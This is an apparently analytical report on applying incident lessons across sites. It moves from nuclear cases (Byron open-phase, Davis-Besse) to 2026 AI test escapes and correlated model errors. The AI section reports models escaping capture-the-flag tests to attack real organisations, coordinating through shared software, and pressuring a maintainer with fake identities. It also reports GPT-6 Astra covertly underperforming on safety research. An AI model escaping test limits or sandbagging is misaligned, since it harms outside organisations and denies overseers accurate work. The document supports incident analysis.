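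Weighting can also make a plant look safer than it is, because it reduces the number of events but not the number of years. If only half of the 200 reactor-years came from plants with a shared fuel tank, the fuel event happened once in 100 relevant years and should add 0.01 per year to this plant's rate instead of 0.005.

The same calculation would be hard to do for AI agents across the industry. The NRC can count reactor-years because plants send in monthly operating reports and its staff phone every plant each morning, as St. Germain explains. Public AI incident databases collect events, but not the number of agents in use or how long they ran. A developer could estimate rates for its own model if it counted both failures and use.

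### Byron: asking every plant the same question

Large power lines carry electricity on three conductors, called phases, and big motors need all three. On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke on the line that brought outside power to the second reactor at Byron, in Illinois, and one conductor came loose. The NRC's *Inspection of the Licensees' Implementation of Industry Initiative* (2020) reports that two of the four pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water were running on that line, and that their low voltage made the reactor shut down automatically. The other two pumps then switched to the faulty line, as designed, and stopped as well.

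The safety equipment also stayed connected to the line. The relays that should have disconnected it didn't detect the missing phase, so the emergency diesels didn't start. After about eight minutes, the operators worked out what was wrong and disconnected the line by hand, which started the diesels. A delay of a few more minutes could have damaged the pump seals and let cooling water leak out of the reactor system.

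Four weeks later an insulator of the same type broke at Byron's first reactor. This time the fault drew enough current for other relays to disconnect the line, and the diesels started automatically. The same broken part could have quite different effects even at one site.

Earlier warnings came when South Texas lost a phase in 2001, the neighbouring plants Nine Mile Point and FitzPatrick in 2005, and Beaver Valley in 2007. Except at South Texas, the fault went unnoticed for weeks because the line was carrying little or no load. A reviewer elsewhere could easily have taken it for a local repair job, when the more useful question was what would have happened if the plant had suddenly needed the line. NRC staff also did not know how important the weakness was until the Byron event, according to *Summary of February 28, 2013, Public Meeting on Bulletin 2012-01* (Basturescu, 2013).

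INPO and the NRC acted quickly after Byron. On 16 February 2012 INPO required every American operator to review whether the lessons applied to it. The NRC sent out an information notice on 1 March and a bulletin on 27 July. It gave the operators of the 104 working reactors and the holders of four licences for new ones 90 days to answer the bulletin (NRC, 2012). It asked them how each plant's protection would detect and respond to a missing phase, and how the safety equipment got its power in normal operation. These questions were better than asking whether the event applied, because the NRC's engineers could judge the answers for themselves.

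Simeone (2016), in *NRC Staff Raises Alarm on Widespread Nuclear Plant Design Flaw*, reports that the NRC's February 2013 review of the answers found the weakness at every operating plant except Seabrook, in New Hampshire. The NRC later wrote more cautiously of "most" reactors. An analyst who gave little weight to the earlier events because those plants had different transformers would have been wrong at nearly every plant. However, a susceptible plant would not necessarily have had an event as serious as Byron's. The effect depends on the transformers, wiring and load, and the other American cases were much milder.

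Some operators argued that the problem didn't apply to them. The AP1000, a newer reactor design, can cool itself after a shutdown without outside power. At the February 2013 meeting, an industry representative asked why the NRC staff's recommendation covered the AP1000. According to Basturescu, the staff answered that outside power still fed the chargers for the safety batteries and ran useful backup cooling. Underwood later still maintained, in *Summary of AP1000 Licensees' Response to Bulletin 2012-01*, that outside power had no safety function in these reactors. In 2018 the operator of two new AP1000s at Vogtle, in Georgia, committed to measures against the fault. The design difference probably reduced the danger, but the report was still relevant.

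Some operators believed that a missing phase would do no harm at their plants because their transformers were larger than necessary. In October 2013 the industry submitted a voluntary plan to the NRC that required "robust" calculations or tests to show this, with tests preferred if the plant could do them safely.

Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, shows why evidence matters. In its answer to the bulletin, Oconee described control room signals that would indicate a missing phase. In December 2015, staff on a routine walk around the equipment found a phase missing at two transformers that the reactors needed for a safe shutdown. No alarm had sounded. The NRC's inspectors explained that an idle transformer carries too little current for the relays to detect the fault. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected that nobody should have expected an alarm, because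 the plant had not finished its modifications. That is a fair point about the new equipment, but Oconee's answer had described signals from the relays it already had.

Deciding that the report applied took about a year, and correcting the problem took ten more. Plants trained their operators and changed their procedures early on, but the permanent detectors gave false alarms. In February 2016, seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency to order immediate corrections or shut the affected plants down. The NRC refused in December 2017, citing the temporary measures and the industry's plan. According to the NRC (2023), plants eventually chose an alarm followed by operator action, instead of automatic disconnection, for about 65 percent of operating reactors. The agency had concluded that automatic disconnection would not make the public substantially safer. It closed the bulletin in March 2023.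 By then, twelve of the reactors it covered had shut down with the work unfinished.

### Davis-Besse in 2002: warnings without follow-up

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor lid. The acid is a normal ingredient of the cooling water, and it had escaped through cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that carry the control rod drives through the lid.

The plant had received warnings about both the acid and the cracks. In 1988 the NRC wrote to operators of pressurised-water reactors about leaking boric acid that had corroded steel at other plants, and asked for assurance that they had a programme to deal with it. In early 2001 engineers at Oconee found cracks running partway around some of their nozzles. B&W had made the reactors at both Oconee and Davis-Besse, so their equipment was closely related. That August the NRC asked operators about their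 own nozzles.

Staff at Davis-Besse had seen boric acid on the lid, but they attributed it to leaking joints above it. This local explanation was easy to believe because those joints had leaked before. The acid could equally well have come from the problem described in the warnings. To find out which, somebody had to clean off the deposits and inspect the metal underneath.

The NRC also failed to follow up. *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (Ader, Barker and colleagues, 2003) examined how the agency used operating experience. It found that the agency collected, screened and evaluated reports, but had no clear plan for how these activities should work together or feed into inspections and licensing. In 1999 the NRC had split the work of its specialist office for operating data between two other offices, without updating its agency-level procedures or putting anyone in charge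 of coordination.

Several of the weaknesses that Ader and colleagues identified made it less likely that anyone would connect a warning with a particular plant:

- The NRC did not routinely send reports to the technical staff who knew the subject.
- It carried out few studies to find recurring problems or to check whether its earlier actions had worked.
- It had no established way of using operating experience to suggest to inspectors what to examine at a plant.
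- Its staff had no convenient way to pass on information that might matter at other plants.

A warning such as the 1988 letter could therefore draw satisfactory replies and then get no further attention. An operator could truthfully answer that it had a programme for boric acid without anyone checking whether the programme would find a leak on the lid.

The task force's findings concern the regulator, so they can't explain every decision at the plant. An earlier NRC task force on Davis-Besse had recommended that the agency assess whether its requirements for plants' own reviews of operating experience were broad and strict enough.

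## A worked case: AI models that broke out of their tests in 2026

In July and August 2026, three AI developers and a British government institute reported that models had acted against real organisations during tests meant to involve only simulated ones. The incidents happened at different sites, but several shared a cause. Some of the companies learned of their own incidents only because someone else had found one first.

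The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Testers turn off some of the model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Developers run many of these tests themselves and leave others to outside organisations, such as Irregular, a company that builds evaluation environments, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In every incident described here, a model got onto the internet through a software flaw or an open connection and acted against real systems while trying to complete its task.

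### How the news travelled

| Date in 2026 | Report or notice | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | Public |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models may be responsible | Private |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | Public |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the organisations its models broke into | Private |
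| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of an incident in its tests | Private |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents at Irregular | Public |
| 3 August | AISI notifies OpenAI of an incident in its tests | Private |
| 4 August | OpenAI and AISI report these incidents | Public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident at Irregular | Public, through the press |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report | Public |
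| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident at Irregular | Public |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens. It also advised other companies to have a model ready on their own machines in case they are attacked, because the commercial AI models it first tried would not analyse the attack logs, as their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

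OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and on 17 July it responded to the report as a possible victim, asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research network. According to OpenAI's later technical report, investigators found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins, and the address of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing it.

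OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day, well before it had finished investigating. It gave few details, but it named the kind of test and explained that the models had escaped from a closed environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day.

All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test instructions told the models they had no internet access, when they did. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. By the time it published, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

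Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, a spokesperson said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. All three developers take part in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but OpenAI and Meta learned of their cases from their supplier.

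Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that finding "the exact same problem" at such a convenient time was either a stunt or a sign of inattention. The timing arose because Irregular learned of the problem through Anthropic's search and then alerted other customers. The charge of inattention is fairer, since neither OpenAI nor Meta had found its own case.

AISI discovered its incident independently on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

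News accounts disagree about when the Meta incident was first reported. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, gives the date as Thursday, 6 August. However, 5 August is almost certainly right, because Willison (2026) quotes a news story in which Meta's spokesperson had confirmed the incident on Wednesday, and Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) also dates the disclosure to 5 August. The extent of the damage is less clear. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems, but ComplexDiscovery points out that Meta confirmed only the break-in.

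### Causes that other sites could share

The incidents look alike from outside, but their causes connect different groups of organisations.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Relation | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown flaw in software that supplies program packages | OpenAI's own environment | Shared supplier | Other users of that software |
| An internet connection left open by mistake | Irregular's environments | Shared supplier | Irregular's customers |
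| A fictional target with the same name as a real website | One of Irregular's scenarios | Shared supplier, or the same way of working | Irregular's customers, and anyone who invents targets |
| Internet access given on purpose, without clear limits on its use | AISI | Same way of working | Testers who allow internet access |
| Tasks the model could not complete as intended | OpenAI and AISI, and some of Anthropic's runs | Same way of working | Anyone who tests agents on very hard tasks |

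The route OpenAI's models took to the internet was the most site-specific of these. It depended on flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's package software, and on how OpenAI had connected its test machines to it. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws so JFrog could fix them for its other customers, but that fix would not help an AI developer that used different package software.

The mistake at Irregular affected three developers with separate models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls it a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent model failures. This describes well how the models got onto the internet, but their own behaviour also contributed to what they did there.

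The companies describe the mistake differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic wrote of a misunderstanding between itself and its partner. Irregular, the supplier, acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally made internet access available, and promised to agree each test's setup with customers more clearly. For another company, the fact that neither side had checked matters more than who was at fault. Anthropic listed checking every internet connection before the test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

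Irregular also argues that the public disclosures all concern one issue, which came from a single scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's report contradicts the claim of a single scenario, since it describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The matching name explains only one of those three, plus cases at other developers. The cause that all the incidents share is the open connection. By September the developers had reported at least six incidents at Irregular (four by Anthropic and one each by OpenAI and Meta), although models from different developers seem to have attacked the same website.

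The last row of the table probably applies most widely. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones agents discussed with each other during the attack. At AISI, faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible to complete without going outside the exercise. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. AISI cautions that such obstacles aren't the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed. Still, any tester could check whether each task has a permitted solution and whether an agent has a way to give up.

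### Searching for the flaw or for the problem

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic could have looked for the same flaw in the same kind of package software. That search would have missed its own incidents, because its models had used a connection that was already open, in an environment another company had built. Anthropic could then have recorded that the report did not apply, citing a real difference in design.

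Instead, it looked for runs in which a model could have reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. In effect, it restated the cause without the product names. The table below compares three questions a developer or tester could have asked.

| Question | OpenAI's incident | Incidents at Irregular | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do our tests use the software with this flaw? | Found | Missed | Missed |
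| Which runs could have reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed? | Found | Found | Missed |
| In which runs did a model act on anything outside the exercise? | Found | Found | Found |

The second question doesn't cover the AISI incident because AISI didn't intend its environment to be closed. Its evaluation began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. That disclosure applied directly to the evaluation as a warning that agents stuck on a hard task may turn to real systems, but a reader who took it as a warning about escapes could reasonably have decided that it didn't apply to a test with open internet access. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

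Answering the third question uncovers the most but takes the most work, since someone has to examine what the models did in every run. Irregular says this is difficult because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity, and the real attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

Anthropic asked a good question but did not apply it to every relevant run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

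Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR also checked its own tests and reported in a security update on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outside organisations (METR, 2026).

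### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six were attacks on the same company, so the six runs made up three incidents.

> 141,006 / 6 ≈ 23,500

The rate of one relevant run in 23,500 is a poor measure of the review's value, because it depends heavily on how many harmless runs the reviewers include. After the September search, Anthropic knew of seven such runs among 481 million transcripts, or one in about 69 million. That rate is almost 3,000 times lower, but the company knew more than before and could be more confident that it had missed nothing serious.

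The figure also does not measure how often Irregular's environments failed. Anthropic selected runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and has not published how many had a live connection. If only 6,000 had one, the rate among those would be one in 1,000. Irregular's own estimate is fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it did not explain exactly which runs it counted.

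The value of the review depends on what people could do with the results. Anthropic stopped its tests, and organisations that had not noticed the break-ins could start repairs. Irregular closed the connection and warned other customers. Irregular later cut off all internet access for the models it tests, Semafor reported. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. If the causes of the six runs had been unrelated, the review would have found just as many runs but helped far fewer people.

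The review also took little effort relative to the problem. An AI agent did much of the searching, and Anthropic found all three incidents within two days. Even if the search had found nothing, it would have been worthwhile, because it could have given Anthropic evidence that the warning did not apply.

### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI's models had been getting around their network restrictions for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent that needed files for a training task tried to reach the internet and failed. Other agents began leaving messages for each other in shared software, and by 26 May agents had got online. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May.

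On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the shared software, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, removed the logins and blocked the known flaws. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

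According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance, even though another team had seen it in May. Babcock & Wilcox had the same lack of "closure" before Three Mile Island.

The July repair also shows the difference between the extent of a condition and the extent of a cause. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found. But the agents had tasks they could not complete and worked beside shared software that was connected to the internet, so they were likely to look for another flaw. If staff had asked how else the agents could get out, they might have kept the tests closed for longer.

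News outlets drew different conclusions from this history. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, which matches the company's own account. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than the company, which wrote only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Still, if OpenAI had kept the tests suspended after 5 July, the agents running those tests could not have attacked Hugging Face a week later.

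Other developers might have benefited from an early warning too. The May events were too minor for the reporting laws to apply, but OpenAI could have privately told other developers in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. Anthropic's review took two days once it had a reason to start, so with that warning it might have found the open connection in early June. That would have been too late to prevent the January and April incidents, but perhaps in time to prevent later ones.

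### Criticism of the disclosures

By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more information about how the attack had happened than OpenAI's first statement had given, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. When Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack a few days later, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins considered OpenAI's statement primarily public relations and only secondarily an admission of fault, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

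The tone may have deserved that criticism, but the short statement was enough for Anthropic to begin its search. If OpenAI had waited for its full report on 26 August, Anthropic would probably have started five weeks later. The statement did not include a second lesson, that agents in separate tests could cooperate through shared software. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that OpenAI's researchers described this publicly on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. If other developers had known earlier, they could have looked for messages between runs as well as for internet access.

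Anthropic published quickly and later had to correct its explanation. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models believed that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also conceded that it should not have relied so much on what the models said they believed. A developer that acted only on the July report would have checked its network connections, which was still worth doing, but might not have examined how its models respond to evidence that a system is real.

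Irregular published its report later in August, after the customers involved had made their own statements, and wrote that it had waited out of respect for their disclosure processes. The delay did little harm to those customers, since Irregular had already fixed the problem and told them. But other companies that build tests could have started checking their fictional names earlier if Irregular had not waited.

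Irregular gives them something useful to check. When it designed the exercise, it looked for real companies with the same name but missed a little-known website. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, because people register new web addresses all the time. But its report doesn't give dates or the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not test any of the report's claims. Woodward also noted that Irregular variously blames the matching name on human oversight, an obscure website and newly registered addresses. Repeating the check would help mainly with newly registered addresses.

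AISI's report was more useful to other testers. In it, AISI named the models, gave the number of runs, and acknowledged which of its own decisions had contributed. A tester that allows internet access could compare its own practice with AISI's from the report alone. On 1 October, AISI followed up by describing the security changes it had made and the work still to do.

### What stayed private and who investigated

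Private notices suited information that only one recipient could use. OpenAI notified the owners of outside services whose customers' accounts its agents had used. AISI worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. Neither had to publish names or working attack methods to do so.

Some information took a long time to get outside the companies. Anthropic's staff did not discover its January incident until August, so the affected organisation can't have heard about it from Anthropic before then. The supplier, Irregular, did not disclose in its report how many customers' models had reached the internet, and it promised a white paper on safer testing without giving a publication date. Meta promised a full retrospective but had not released one when ComplexDiscovery compared the cases.

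Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were involved. On 7 August Senator Blunt Rochester's office wrote to Meta to question its containment, its monitoring and its rules for reducing safeguards during tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In August The Record found it unclear whether regulators or police had opened investigations, and neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed any regulator. Questioning one developer can show what that developer did, but Irregular is better placed to know how far the shared mistake extended.

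METR has the widest view of any outside organisation. With Redwood Research, an AI safety group, it investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It has also signed an agreement with Anthropic for an investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. AISI also intends to commission a review from METR. METR could compare incidents across the three organisations, somewhat as INPO does across nuclear plants, but it needs an invitation from each.

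## How far an AI failure carries to other models and other sites

When a company reads about a failure involving an AI model it also runs, it needs to know whether the model or something at the other site caused the failure. If it runs a different model, it needs to know whether models from different developers tend to fail alike. The 2026 break-ins could not settle either question, because models from three developers had failed in one supplier's environments. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving many models the same test.

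### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to another set of 12,032. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right. In the 71-model set, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if both had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In the 349-model set, the average pair did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

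Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. Accuracy also mattered, and in the smaller set it mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often. The first two numbers below are the effects of each model's accuracy, and the third is the extra effect when both are accurate:

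> 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.135

Buying a model from a different company offers limited protection against shared failures, and perhaps less as models improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

A third is probably too low an estimate of chance agreement, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would tend to choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by taking each pair among 38 models and using the other 36 to estimate how often an unrelated pair would choose the same wrong answer. On average, models still agreed more often than this estimate.

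The strongest recent models also share many errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test in which 44 models classified 483 passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate. Between them they got 43 passages wrong, and they shared 27 of those errors, so each must have made 35. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three:

> 35 × 35 / 483 ≈ 2.5

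Some of the 27 passages may simply have been ambiguous, which the comparison can't rule out. Only two passages defeated all 44 models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, yet at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A deployer that checks an incident report by asking several other models and trusting the majority could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

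Models' errors can correlate even when the models don share a fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. If three forecasters gave every event a probability near 50 percent for unrelated reasons, they would all be about 50 percentage points too low when the event happened and 50 too high when it didn't, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly. Test formats can also create misleading patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined 24 models and found that the largest common pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended mostly on one small model.

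### Which failures are likely to recur elsewhere

Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from most deployers' work. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, studied assistants that answer questions about meetings. They searched for questions that three OpenAI models answered badly, found 1,047, and tested five models on all of them, including one from DeepSeek and one from Meta. All five models failed on only 124 questions, or 11.8 percent. But DeepSeek's model failed on 48 percent and Meta's on 64 percent, even though the researchers had not used either model to find the questions.

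Failures of the strongest OpenAI model recurred in the two weaker ones 51 to 54 percent of the time, while failures of the weaker models recurred in stronger ones only 17 to 20 percent of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI evaluator marked the answers, and in a separate check it caught 81 percent of the bad ones, but the difference is large enough to be useful. If a strong model misreads who promised what in a meeting, the operator of a weaker model should assume its own assistant may make the same mistake.

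Whether models share a failure also depends on the type of task. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), every model's most common error when summarising text was to reveal names it should have left out, but the same models made different errors when writing chemical structures. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes three leading models that all mistook camphor, which is poisonous, for sugar when a user asked in Tamil whether it was safe to eat. The researchers suspect that all three share a gap in their training data. On other prompts, the same models failed in quite different ways.

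Code written by different models can also fail the same tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Shared failures were far more common than independent errors would explain. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

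A deployer would like to know in advance which other models' failures to worry about. Tieman and Markou tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. A compressor saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with common patterns take up less space together:

> distance = (size together − smaller size alone) / larger size alone

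If two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes alone and to 1,700 bytes together, the distance is 700 / 1,200, or about 0.58. The researchers then shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured the distances again, and removed whatever the shuffled text could explain, so that what remained reflected how the models arranged their text. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement on errors and 1 means complete agreement, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. When the answers were compared by meaning instead, the most and least similar pairs scored almost the same.

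The relationship is modest, but it had the same direction on all ten sets of questions. Anyone who can use two models can make the comparison, without access to their weights. The comparison hasn't yet been shown to work for agents that use tools.

Past test results can also help predict whether a failure will carry over to another model. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted each of 17 models' failures from those of the model most similar to it in earlier tests. The method scored 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It worked less well for older open models with few past results.

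### GPT-6 Astra: a fault the earlier model lacked

In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling the user. This failure did not follow the usual pattern from stronger models to weaker ones. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account, OpenAI gave the model pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, according to passages of OpenAI's report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

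Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 points without them and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the runs in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. But the doubts may not have caused the poor work, since the more sensitive tasks could also have been harder.

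Both models came from the same company, so a deployer that judged relevance by developer would have suspected Sol too. The difference apparently arose during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from scored attempts. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points in that stage. One automatic grader used in training rated covert underperformance relatively favourably in some tests. OpenAI also found a set of training examples that made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. When OpenAI subtracted that set's effect from the finished model's weights, the gap disappeared, but further experiments did not show that the set alone was responsible.

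Other developers can use these findings even though the cause is unsettled. They can check whether their own graders reward a model that quietly does less than it was asked, and they can test their models for the behaviour. AISI has developed tests of whether models sabotage safety research and has run them on four Claude models.

The deployer's instructions also affected the result. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half, which would turn 6 points into about 9. A company that read the report and added "be careful" to its system prompt would probably have made the problem worse.

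### One model on three cloud platforms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a fault in a model can affect every application that uses it. A fault in the servers that run the model may spread less widely, because two deployers of the same model may reach it through different servers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults from August and September 2025. Customers could use Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

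| Fault | Anthropic's own platform | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at the peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Not affected | Not affected |
| Compiler bug that disrupted the choice of words | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not affected | Not affected |

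The percentages are not strictly comparable. Anthropic does not state that the 16 percent refers to its own platform, though the context suggests it, and the Vertex AI figure covers about three weeks rather than a peak. Still, the differences are very large. Two companies using identical prompts and the same version of Sonnet 4 could have had very different experiences in late August, and a Vertex AI customer could have correctly concluded that nothing was wrong.

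Some short requests were going to servers set up for very long inputs, and a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more there. The system tended to keep each user on the same server, so the errors affected some users more than others. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and some had many. A deployer that sent a few test requests might have reached the right server every time.

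Anthropic's first list of affected models was also incomplete. On 12 September, an update to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the faults. A deployer of Opus 3 that had dismissed the notice because it named other models needed to check again. This is a good reason to keep following a report after deciding that it doesn't apply.

Companies that run open models on their own machines face additional kinds of failure. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined failures that users reported with three families of open models. Problems with infrastructure, configuration or usage caused 74 percent of the failures for Llama, 73 percent for Qwen and 58 percent for DeepSeek. The researchers see this as evidence of a weakness in the software and equipment that all three share. That may be partly true, but the categories are broad,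 and two users can have different configuration problems.

### Same software, different surroundings

Local conditions can change the result even when the model and servers work identically. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model correctly identifies 80 percent of patients who develop sepsis and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of those who don't. Each hospital has 1,000 patients, but the first treats much sicker people.

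| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 7% |

The model recognises sepsis equally well at both hospitals, but the second has fewer cases, and nurses there find that 93 percent of the alarms are false. The second hospital might therefore report that the model had failed, while the first would see no such problem. The useful lesson is that a hospital with few cases should expect mostly false alarms and perhaps needs a different threshold.

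If the model caught only 50 percent of cases at the second hospital, the cause would lie elsewhere, for example in blood test results reaching the model several hours later there. To tell these situations apart, each hospital has to measure both the share of cases the model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. A hospital that shares only its overall accuracy will hide the difference.

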